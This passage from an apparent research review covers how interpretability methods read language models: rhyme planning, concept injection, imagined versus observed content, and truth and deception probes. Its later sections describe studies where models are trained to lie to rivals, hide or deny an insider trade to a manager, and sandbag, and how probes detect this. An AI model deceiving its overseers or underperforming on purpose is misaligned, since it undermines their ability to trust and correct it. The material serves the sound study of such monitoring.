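Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future word is not enough to show planning. A model that always continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable outputs but doesn't need to plan them. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it both to produce the planned word and to prepare a suitable context for that word.

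A model given "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The smallest always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. They then looked for features that were active before the article and were linked to the planned word. A feature counted if it made that word more likely, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The models got worse at choosing "an" when these features were set to zero, and better when they were multiplied by five. Like Lindsey and colleagues' features, they seemed to represent the word itself, not specifically a plan to write it. This is further evidence for a shared code when the planned word is only one or two words away.

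Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyming features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for ordinary rhymes in the largest model. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models mostly seemed to carry the sound forward and choose a word near the end of the line.

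*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged a model's activity over first lines ending in one sound, such as "-ain", subtracted the average for another, such as "-ick", and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

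To check whether the models prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from a finished second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first one. The models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and when the line had been written under steering, they supplied the new rhyme about as reliably. These results may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the interventions differed. Maar and colleagues changed all the activity that distinguished the two sounds, while Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that met their definition of a rhyming feature, and Hanna and Ameisen say this definition missed many such features.

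Success at the last word is also weaker evidence of a plan than success at the line break. A model needs to store how "brick" sounds to rhyme with it, and changing that stored information will change the rhyme even if the model hasn't yet planned how to end the next line. The effect on the intervening words suggests that the model is doing more than storing a sound, but it doesn't show that the model had already chosen a word.

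Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word each model later wrote, so the labels came from later behaviour, as in Sokoban. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the words that followed. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies.

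They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer, though the estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the same replacement had almost no effect at any layer, but replacing the activity at the last word of the first line worked well. These models evidently kept taking the rhyme from that word.

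A probe at the line break could therefore predict the rhyme in all three models, even though only one of them used a plan there. In the other two, the probe may have been reading a copy of the first line's sound that had little influence on what the model wrote. Its predictions would still look accurate because the model used the same sound elsewhere.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude experiment in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Interventions worked best at or next to the last token before the rhyme word, and only two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme produced changes large enough to affect the text. Adding a word's features at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end, which the intervention was meant to change, stayed the same.

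Jacopin selected features by which words they promote, so the search could have missed features that represent a word without immediately promoting it. Another experiment avoided this problem by replacing all activity in every layer at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation.

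Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3.1 70B apparently doesn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the open models are small by current standards. If planning grows with scale, as Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest, the strongest models of late 2026 may plan further ahead than any model in these experiments.

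## Imagined concepts, and whether they are marked as imagined

Researchers can check a decoded rhyme plan against the word the model later writes, but they can't check imagined content this way. The nearest equivalent of an imagery experiment for a language model is to tell it to think about one thing while it writes about another.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1. Each prompt gave the model an ordinary sentence to write, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". One version of the prompt told the model to think about aquariums while writing the sentence, and another told it not to. Both told it to write only the sentence.

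To measure how strongly the model represented aquariums, Lindsey needed a vector for the word, meaning a direction in the space of the model's activations. This came from a separate prompt, "Tell me about aquariums". Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

aquarium vector = activations for "Tell me about aquariums" − average activations for "Tell me about [other word]"

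The subtraction removes whatever all these requests have in common. Lindsey then calculated the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at each token of the sentence about the painting. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Vectors for other unrelated words provided a baseline.

In every model, the similarity was higher with an instruction to think about the word than with an instruction not to. In most models, it was above the baseline even with the instruction not to. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. It tended to be larger in older and less capable models. Within a sentence, the similarity spiked at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern.

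The models differed most in the last layer, which determines the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the similarity in that layer was still above the baseline, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the similarity had fallen to the baseline, so these models apparently represented the word without moving towards saying it.

Despite this fall in similarity, the model may still represent aquariums in another direction. Lindsey recorded the vector when the model was about to talk about aquariums, so in the last layer it probably reflects the opening words of that reply. A low similarity there means that the model isn't about to say something of that kind.

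The way the vector was built also makes this an imperfect test of transfer from observed to imagined content. When Lindsey recorded the activations, the model had just read the word and was preparing to talk about it, so the vector may represent both the word the model had read and the reply it was planning.

### A copy of the word

The main problem is that the word "aquariums" is in the prompt, so the activations may contain a copy of it whether or not the model does anything like imagining. Such a copy may explain why the similarity was above the baseline even under instructions not to think about the word.

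Both instructions contain the word, so simple copying doesn't explain the gap between them. The vector might instead respond to whether the word appears in a positive or a negative phrase. To test this, Lindsey tried pairs of prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". In Opus 4.1, the gap within these pairs was much smaller or absent. Offering a reward or threatening a punishment for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to think or not to think about it. When the reward or punishment depended on whether the user thought about the word, the gap was again weak or absent.

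The activations therefore depend on the instruction about the word. But an instruction to think about aquariums could just make the model draw more heavily on that word in the prompt, and the vector would then pick up a stronger copy of the input rather than content the model had generated. Lindsey also acknowledges that the activity may partly come from preparing to write about the word, despite the instruction to write nothing else.

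A harder test would use a prompt that describes a glass tank for keeping fish without naming it. The activations could still contain copies of "glass" and "fish", but the model would have to supply "aquarium" itself.

### Imagining one thing while looking at another

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a similar test on Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open model from Google that takes both pictures and text as input. For example, the model might be given a picture of a zebra and write "This is a photo of a zebra" after being told to imagine a pizza, told not to think about a pizza, or given no extra instruction. The sentence was the same each time, so differences in what the model wrote can't explain differences in its activations.

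The researchers tested 150 concepts and built a vector for each from a "Tell me about" prompt, as Lindsey had. At layers 37 to 61, the activations were closer to the concept's vector after "imagine" than after "do not think about" for 95% to 99% of concepts. As a control, they made the same comparison with the vector for an unrelated concept, such as guitar when the instruction mentioned pizza. The activations were closer to that vector after "imagine" in only 35% to 59% of cases, so the instruction did not simply move the activations closer to every concept.

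They also built vectors from pictures. For pizza, they averaged the activations at the image positions when the model was given a picture of a pizza, then subtracted the average for all the concept pictures. This is closer to the brain experiments, because the vector comes from activity in response to a picture and is tested on activity during an instruction to imagine. At layers 37 to 53, the similarity was higher after "imagine" for 85% to 93% of concepts.

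However, these vectors may represent the concept of a pizza more than its appearance. The word vector closest to a picture vector belonged to the same concept for only 4% of concepts at layer 13, but for a third at layer 37 and two-thirds at layer 53. Picture vectors and word vectors therefore become more alike in the later layers, where the imagery test worked. The word "pizza" was also in the prompt, so a copy of it could affect both measurements.

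The percentages are the share of concepts that moved in the expected direction, not decoding accuracy, so a tiny but consistent difference would give 100%. The test doesn't show how often a decoder could pick the imagined concept out of the 150, or how much worse it would do than on seen pictures, so it gives no retention ratio. The two instructions also differ in their verbs as well as in the word "not", whereas Lindsey's differ only in the negation.

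### Putting a concept into the model

Researchers can keep the word out of the prompt by adding its vector to the model's activations, a technique called concept injection. In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named about 20% of the injected concepts. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one.

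Most of *Did I See It or Think It?* concerns whether models can tell such a concept from something they see. The researchers changed the activations as follows:

new activations = old activations + α × (length of old activations) × concept vector

The concept vector has length 1, so an α of 0.2 adds a change one-fifth as long as the original activations. In the main test, the researchers made this change at layer 37 and only at the positions where the model writes its answer, so it didn't affect how the model read the picture or the question. In the prompt, they told the model that an injected thought is separate from the image and asked it to name the main object it saw, report whether someone had injected a thought, and name the thought.

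With a plain grey picture, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 44.7% of trials. In 34.7%, it also named the right concept as the thought without listing it as something it saw. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only three times, and it reported none when the researchers added random vectors of the same relative size. Under the same injection, the model produced the exact concept word 31.3% of the time when asked about injected thoughts but 3.3% of the time when asked for the first word to come to mind, so the injection did more than make the model likely to say the word.

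The researchers found no comparable ability in the other five models they tested. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported an injection in 61% of trials but correctly named the concept in only about 3%. (One of the five did not follow the first-word prompt, so they could not make the full comparison for it.)

Even Gemma often treated the injected concept as part of the picture. The table shows how its answers changed with the wording of the prompt and where the concept was injected. The picture was grey in every case.

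| Test | Names the concept as an injected thought | Reports seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Without the sentence separating thoughts from the image | 10% | 65% |
| Asks about an injection before asking what the model sees | 0% | 17.3% |
| Introduction adapted from Lindsey's prompt | 0% | 52% |
| Main prompt, picture vector added at the image positions (layer 21) | 0% | 46.7% |

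Injection strength also mattered, as Gemma never reported seeing the injected concept when α was 0.1 but did so in 51% of trials when α was 0.4. Showing the model a picture of a different object reduced correct reports of a thought from 34.7% to 2.7%. When the picture showed the injected concept itself, the model nearly always reported seeing it, but at layer 37 it also reported it as a thought only about 1% of the time.

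The opposite mistake also occurred. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the concept pictures when nothing had been injected. The thoughts it reported were often associations with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

These confusions also affected ordinary descriptions. The researchers chose an object that was absent from each of 108 photographs, then asked for one-sentence captions in prompts that didn't mention thoughts. No caption mentioned the absent object without an injection. When the researchers added the object's picture vector at the image positions, 87% of the captions mentioned it.

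### Content without a reliable source

In the first four rows of the table, the researchers added the same vectors at the same layer and relative strength. A decoder that tracks activity along one of these vectors would therefore measure the same relative increase under every prompt. But Gemma mostly reported the concept as a thought under one prompt and as something it saw under another, so the increase alone can't show which report the model will give.

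A model that gives a wrong report may still have the concept, and may even have its source right. When the prompt asked about an injection first, the researchers pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" by adding another vector at layer 45. Gemma then reported the right concept as a thought in 38.7% of trials, so the concept had already been available. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey, the same vector produced more reports of an injection, but the model still listed the concept as something it saw in 49% of trials. The researchers interpret this as a mistake about the source.

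They also tested at which layers a visible object interferes with reports of a thought. In trials with a picture, they replaced the activations at the image positions with those for a grey picture, starting at different layers. When the replacement started at layer 5 or 15, correct reports of a thought returned to about 33%. When it started at layer 25 or later, these reports stayed below 3%, and Gemma reported seeing the injected concept in 69% to 77% of trials. One explanation is that by layer 25 the model already represents that an object is in view, and the injected concept then determines which object it is. The researchers did not measure such a representation directly.

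A model may give correct reports without recognising an internal source. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an injection also makes a model's activity unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference.

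Gemma's answers fit this explanation in one respect. When strong random vectors were added at the image positions, it reported an injection in up to 46% of trials. When picture vectors were added there instead, it usually reported an object and almost never an injection. Gemma seems to have treated the meaningful vectors as part of the picture and noticed that the random ones didn't belong. If so, its ability to detect injections probably won't help much with ordinary imagined content, such as a cup in a conversation about cups, which is neither meaningless nor unusual.

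Injection is also artificial. When a model imagines a concept by itself, other activity may mark where the concept came from, and an added vector would lack that activity. Some models also do better at keeping an injected concept separate from the text they are reading. Lindsey injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence, and all of them could name the concept and copy the sentence at rates well above chance. They may do this by retrieving the text from earlier layers and the "thought" from later ones.

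### How people tell imagining from seeing

Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to distinguish internally generated content from perceived content. People need it because the brain reuses its perceptual system to imagine, which is also largely why decoders trained on seeing transfer to imagining. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, give the example of imagining whether a couch will fit through a door. A separate system for imagining would need its own copy of everything the brain has learned about how objects look and move. Reusing the perceptual system avoids this duplication, but the brain then has to work out whether activity in that system comes from perceiving or imagining.

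Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, compared three accounts of how it might do so. People might keep the two signals separate. They might discount whatever they are trying to imagine, so that a real object passes for imagination. Or the two signals might add together, and people might judge the result real if it is strong enough:

combined signal = imagery + a × sensory input

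judge it real if combined signal > threshold

Here, *a* is the weight given to the sensory input. A 1910 experiment by Mary Cheves West Perky seemed to support discounting. Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while secretly projecting faint images of the same objects there, and none of the participants noticed the projections.

In Dijkstra and Fleming's online version, people imagined a tilted striped pattern while looking at flickering noise. On the tenth and last trial, a faint real pattern gradually appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

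Of the 272 participants in the analysis, 41% judged the pattern real when it matched what they were imagining, compared with 25% when it didn't, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts. Among people whose imagined pattern matched, those who judged the pattern real rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't, with averages of 3.1 and 2.2 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, 339 people saw no real pattern, and those who thought they had seen one reported more vivid imagery than those who didn't. Both results fit the idea that imagery and perception combine into one signal, which people judge real when it passes a threshold.

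Brain scans of 35 other people provided some support. In three regions towards the front of the brain, decoders transferred between how vividly people imagined a picture and how clearly they saw one, though they read only the strength of the experience and not what the picture showed. Their accuracy was 52% to 53%, compared with 50% by chance.

A later brain-imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), located the combined signal in the fusiform gyrus, a region of visual cortex. Activity there predicted on each trial whether people would confuse imagining with seeing, and it interacted with a frontal network that encoded their yes-or-no judgements.

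Strength can't always distinguish imagining from perceiving, though. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea note that imagined scenes are sometimes rich in detail. Effort isn't a sure sign of imagining either, since images can come to mind involuntarily and people also direct their attention when they look at real things. Dijkstra and colleagues expect the brain to weigh several kinds of evidence. *Imagery* (2026) likewise argues that vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often move imagined objects at will.

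Another possibility is that the brain has a separate signal for whether something is real. *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) looked for one by statistically aligning brain activity during seeing with activity during imagining. In some regions, alignment made the two sets of activity more similar overall but didn't improve the decoding of what people saw or imagined. Such regions might represent whether an object is real, regardless of what it is. The three candidate regions are in frontal, parietal and occipital cortex, but the evidence is indirect and comes from a conference abstract.

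Single neurons also contain information about whether an object is seen or imagined. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Wadia and colleagues report that a decoder could distinguish the two using only a few neurons in the ventral temporal cortex. The patients closed their eyes to imagine, so the decoder could be detecting the absence of visual input, which wouldn't help to identify something imagined with open eyes.

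Gemma was more likely to treat stronger injections as seen, which resembles the human account. But its answers also changed with the prompt's wording when the injection strength stayed the same. That could correspond to a change in the threshold, which Dijkstra and Fleming think may also vary with context in people. Perky's participants, for instance, had little reason in 1910 to suspect a hidden projector. However, nobody has shown that Gemma compares a combined signal with a threshold, so the similarity could be superficial.

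### Implausible is not the same as imagined

A language model might also represent whether an event could happen. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies four categories of event, illustrated with ways to chill a drink. Using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using yesterday is inconceivable, because "chilling a drink using yesterday" makes no sense.

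Researchers recorded a model's activations at the final full stop of paired sentences that differed mainly in the category of event they described, such as probable and impossible. They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a vector separating the two categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along the vector. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as or better than comparing how likely the model was to write each sentence, including on sentences from other datasets. Results were less consistent in smaller models.

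The vectors also reflected borderline cases. The researchers fitted a simple model to predict what share of people would call an event possible, based on where the sentence describing it lay along three such vectors in Gemma 2 9B. For staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, the predictions were 94%, 67% and 25%, and the actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions based on sentence probability stayed between 59% and 63%.

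The clearest distinctions appeared first, both during training and across successive layers. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

These vectors measure the plausibility of an event, not whether the model treats the event as actual. A held cup is equally plausible whether the robot observes, plans or supposes it. Conversely, a camera may record something very improbable. A reading of "impossible" is some evidence that the content doesn't describe the real world, but a reading of "probable" says little either way. The plans that most need monitoring are possible ones, because a robot can carry them out. (Probes for truth face a related difficulty.)

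### When a decoder reads content but not status

A decoder can therefore be right about the content and still mislead whoever relies on it. Suppose a kitchen robot represents a knife in its gripper at 1,000 moments in a day. At 100 it is holding a knife, at 50 it is planning to pick one up, and at 850 it is only working out what would happen if it picked one up. A perfect decoder for "knife in gripper" returns a high score all 1,000 times. Someone who takes every high score to mean that the robot is holding a knife will be wrong 900 times, and someone who takes it to mean that the robot plans to pick one up will be wrong 950 times.

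Better transfer from observed to imagined states makes this problem worse. A decoder that fails on imagined knives at least does not signal a knife when the robot imagines one. If imagined and observed knives produce identical activity, no threshold will let the decoder separate them.

A difference in strength is only weak evidence of whether a concept is observed or imagined. In the half-gain cup example, where readings for held cups average +2 if observed and +1 if imagined, a threshold of 1.5 would classify a reading correctly only 69% of the time. Averaging 16 independent readings would raise this to 97.7%, but only if every observed cup appeared at full strength and every imagined one at half. That may not hold, because a cup seen in poor light could also average +1 and a vividly imagined one could average +2.

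Observed and imagined content may also be present together. If they are added together, as in Dijkstra and Fleming's account, a robot that sees an empty gripper (−2) while imagining a held cup (+1) will give an average reading of −1. A robot that imagined an empty gripper without seeing either state would give the same reading, so the decoder would miss both the empty gripper the first robot sees and the held cup it imagines.

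World models avoid part of this difficulty because the program that runs them keeps track of which latents came from observations and which from predictions. The latents need not carry that information, and a consistency term trains the two kinds to be as similar as possible. In a language model, observed and imagined content can occupy the same activations at the same token. In newer Claude models, the last layer gives a hint, since the representation of a word that the model only thinks about fades there. But the representation of a word that the model has read and won't repeat might fade in the same way, so fading indicates only that the model isn't about to say the word.

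A researcher could train a second decoder, alongside the one for content, to read whether the system observes, plans or supposes that content. It would need training examples of the same content in each condition, such as a cup that the robot sees, plans to lift or supposes is in its gripper. The researcher would also need to test it on objects absent from the training data. Even then, if every training example of imagining began with the word "imagine", the decoder might learn to detect that word rather than the condition.

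## When the training labels fit more than one reading

A decoder can be right about every observed state and still read something other than what its name suggests. Suppose a robot receives verbal descriptions of a scene and answers questions about it. Three things usually agree: whether the cup is in the gripper, whether the prompt says it is, and whether the robot will answer "yes" when asked. If they agree throughout the training data, a researcher would get the same labels from any of the three, and so the same decoder.

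This is label aliasing, in which two different properties have identical labels on all the training data, so the data can't show which one the decoder reads. The properties come apart once someone supposes or denies something:

| Situation | Cup is in the gripper | Prompt says it is | Robot answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt correctly says that the gripper holds the cup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
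| The prompt correctly says that the gripper is empty | No | No | No |
| The gripper is empty, but the prompt says to suppose that it holds the cup, and the robot plays along | No | Yes | Yes |
| The gripper is empty, the prompt wrongly says that it holds the cup, and the robot corrects the mistake | No | Yes | No |
| The gripper holds the cup, and the prompt says so but tells the robot to answer falsely | Yes | Yes | No |

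If a decoder is trained only on the first two kinds of case, the labels fit all three readings. Adding suppositions (the third row) separates the facts from the other two properties, but what the prompt says and what the robot will answer still have the same labels. A researcher needs at least two of the last three kinds of case to tell all three properties apart.

### Aliasing in truth probes

Truth probes, which read whether a language model is processing a true or a false statement, are a clear example. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early work. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark fitted such probes on simple, uncontroversial facts and found they worked well across datasets on different topics. That same year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that two earlier kinds of truth probe failed on negated statements.

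Aliasing can explain such failures. "Paris is in France" is true and pairs a city with the right country. "Paris is not in France" contains the same pair but is false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could have learned to detect either truth or correct pairing. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the sentence is negated, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

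### The secret-bit game

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so the expected answer matches the truth only for allies. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model answers with one of two letters, using a new code given in each prompt, such as L for 0 and K for 1.

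Jayabahu records four labels for every trial. Here they are for a secret bit of 1 and the code above:

| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The bit the model is supposed to report | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the letter for that report comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The bit the model actually reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

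Because the code changes, a probe for the answer can't just learn a letter. But on ally trials, truth and action always match. If a researcher fits a "truth probe" and an "action probe" on these trials, both have the same activations and labels, so they are the same probe.

On rival trials, the truth and action labels are opposites, which ties the probe's two scores together. AUROC compares positive and negative cases in pairs. Swapping the labels reverses every pair, so each one that the probe ranked correctly now counts as wrong. With ties counted as half:

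AUROC for truth + AUROC for action = 1

If a probe fitted on allies gets 0.2 for truth on rival trials, it must get 0.8 for the expected answer, whatever the model represents, because the two labels are always opposite on those trials. A score far below 0.5 doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth, since a probe that had learned to read the expected answer would also score that low.

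In three training runs, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, just before the model answers, a probe fitted on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, which Jayabahu calls mixed fitting, scored 1.000 in all three runs, so a linear decoder could still read the truth.

The mixed probe was trained on 700 examples and the ally probe on only about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally trials could not have removed the ambiguity, though, because truth and action agree on all of them.

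At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the mixed probe's direction was 54 to 58 degrees from the ally probe's. Reversing the ally probe would have turned it by 180 degrees, so the mixed probe isn't simply its reverse. A linear probe also couldn't identify the truth for both listeners from only the expected answer and the listener's role. It would have to give a high score to an expected answer of 1 for allies and to an expected answer of 0 for rivals, which would require one weight to be both positive and negative. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so it isn't certain that one probe worked equally well for both listeners.

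Aliased labels don't always lead to a reversed reading. Two other models, based on Llama and Mistral, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials, although the training labels were just as ambiguous. Even in the models where the ally probe failed at the final layer, it reached 1.000 at some earlier layer. Jayabahu notes that Alex Mallen and colleagues found something similar in 2024. Their probes, fitted on truthful contexts, usually recovered a model's knowledge from the middle layers even when its output was wrong.

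### Frozen and refitted probes

To test whether a new prompt changes what a model represents, researchers can refit a probe for each prompt or fit one probe and keep it frozen. These methods can give very different results when the labels are aliased.

Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to the same Llama-3.1-8B model, without training it further. A probe fitted on ally trials from one version, then frozen, had AUROCs for truth between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other 14. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials.

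The gap was largest for a version on which the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so ordinary testing gave no reason to prefer either. Both used the same activations, and the frozen probe's score shows that the truth could be decoded from them, so the difference came from the probes. Someone who saw only the refitted probe's scores might have concluded that the wording had reversed how the model represents the truth.

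Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar refitted scores, either. The model lied to rivals about 80% of the time under two of the versions, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

A frozen probe can fail too. In a second task, the model has to infer the bit from a rule and two numbers. For example, the bit might be 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. When Jayabahu froze mixed probes from the first task and applied them to the second, the AUROC for Gemma fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the second task reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests only whether the old direction still works, so a refitted probe is needed to check whether any direction does.

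The same ambiguity affects the within-condition baseline. If a decoder refitted on imagined cups beats one trained on observed cups, the system may represent cups differently when it imagines them, or the new decoder may have picked up something else that fits the labels, such as the word "cup" in the instruction. Higher accuracy on held-out imagined trials can't distinguish these explanations.

### Decodability and belief

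The score of 1.000 shows that a linear decoder can recover the bit while the model is preparing to lie about it, even though a reversed truth probe might suggest that the bit was no longer readable. It doesn't show that the model believes the bit in any further sense.

One reason is that the prompt states the bit, so the decoder may be reading a stored copy of the text. The second task makes simple copying less likely. In the Gemma model trained with rewards, the stated bit was readable by layer 4. In another Gemma model, only told to deceive, the inferred bit was unreadable up to layer 16, after which the probe's AUROC rose to 1.000. Probes fitted on two of the four wordings of this task also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28. But none of the models lied reliably about a bit they had to infer, and Jayabahu's attempts to train one to do so failed.

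Even the inferred bit depends only on the prompt's description of the queues. In the first table's terms, mixed fitting separates the truth from the robot's answer, but not from the content of the prompt. The game never includes a false premise that the model has reason to reject. A decoder trained this way might therefore treat a supposition as true, and its perfect score would not reveal this.

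Jayabahu also tested whether the direction that the mixed probe reads affects what the model says. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding this direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation vector. In a Gemma model that was only instructed to lie, the direction from the ally probe changed answers much more than the one from the mixed probe, even though the mixed probe decoded the truth better. The model must have used the bit somewhere to lie so reliably, but it may not have done so through this direction.

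### How far truth probes carry over

Other studies from 2026 tested probes on several kinds of truth and lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical judgements and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The transfer from facts to fiction is a real success, because no real Frodo exists to make the statement true. But true statements about famous novels are also familiar, so the probe may be detecting what people often write about a story rather than what is true within it.

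The same probes did little better than chance in two other settings, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements violated the instruction. A probe trained on this second setting scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score below 0.5 is unsurprising because the training labels were the reverse of the facts.

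Yet when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the settings together, it worked well on all of them. A direction that worked for every setting existed, but training on a single setting hadn't found it. Mixed fitting gave a similar result in the secret-bit game, though with a much narrower range of material.

Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe would carry over to a new setting. They compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the new setting, giving more weight to directions along which the new activations vary most. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. However, it requires labels from the new setting to train the second probe.

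von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the properties that existing probes confuse with truth. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A falsehood counted as one if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it.

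At first, every true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could do well just by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also ran three tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

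| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
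| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes did about equally well with separate prompts, but two of them fell below chance when the prompt was the same. All four usually picked the wrong sum in the right brackets. They had apparently learned, at least in part, to detect whether the model was following instructions.

The researchers trained their own probe on simple facts, negated facts and questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. Truth and obedience had different labels in the last group. None of the training examples involved the 15 characters, so the score of 0.976 is good evidence that the probe generalized to them. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9 on all three models.

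Such tests can only rule out confusions that somebody has thought of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests of conflicting properties but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. A confusion that the three tests didn't cover must have caused the low score.

### Choosing a reading without new labels

Mixed fitting requires labelled examples in which the competing properties differ. Without them, a researcher has to rely on an assumption about which reading will generalize.

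In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried restricting what a probe can use. They trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. In the first, a model hides an illegal insider trade in a report to its manager. In the second, it denies the trade when asked. In the third, a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly. Ordinary probes had AUROCs of 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the denials and 0.606 on sandbagging.

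The researchers then described the training activations by their 100 main directions of variation, known as principal components. They searched for the best small set of these and found that a probe trained on role-playing with only 8 to 15 components performed nearly as well as one trained on the new data. But they needed labels from the new data to choose the components.

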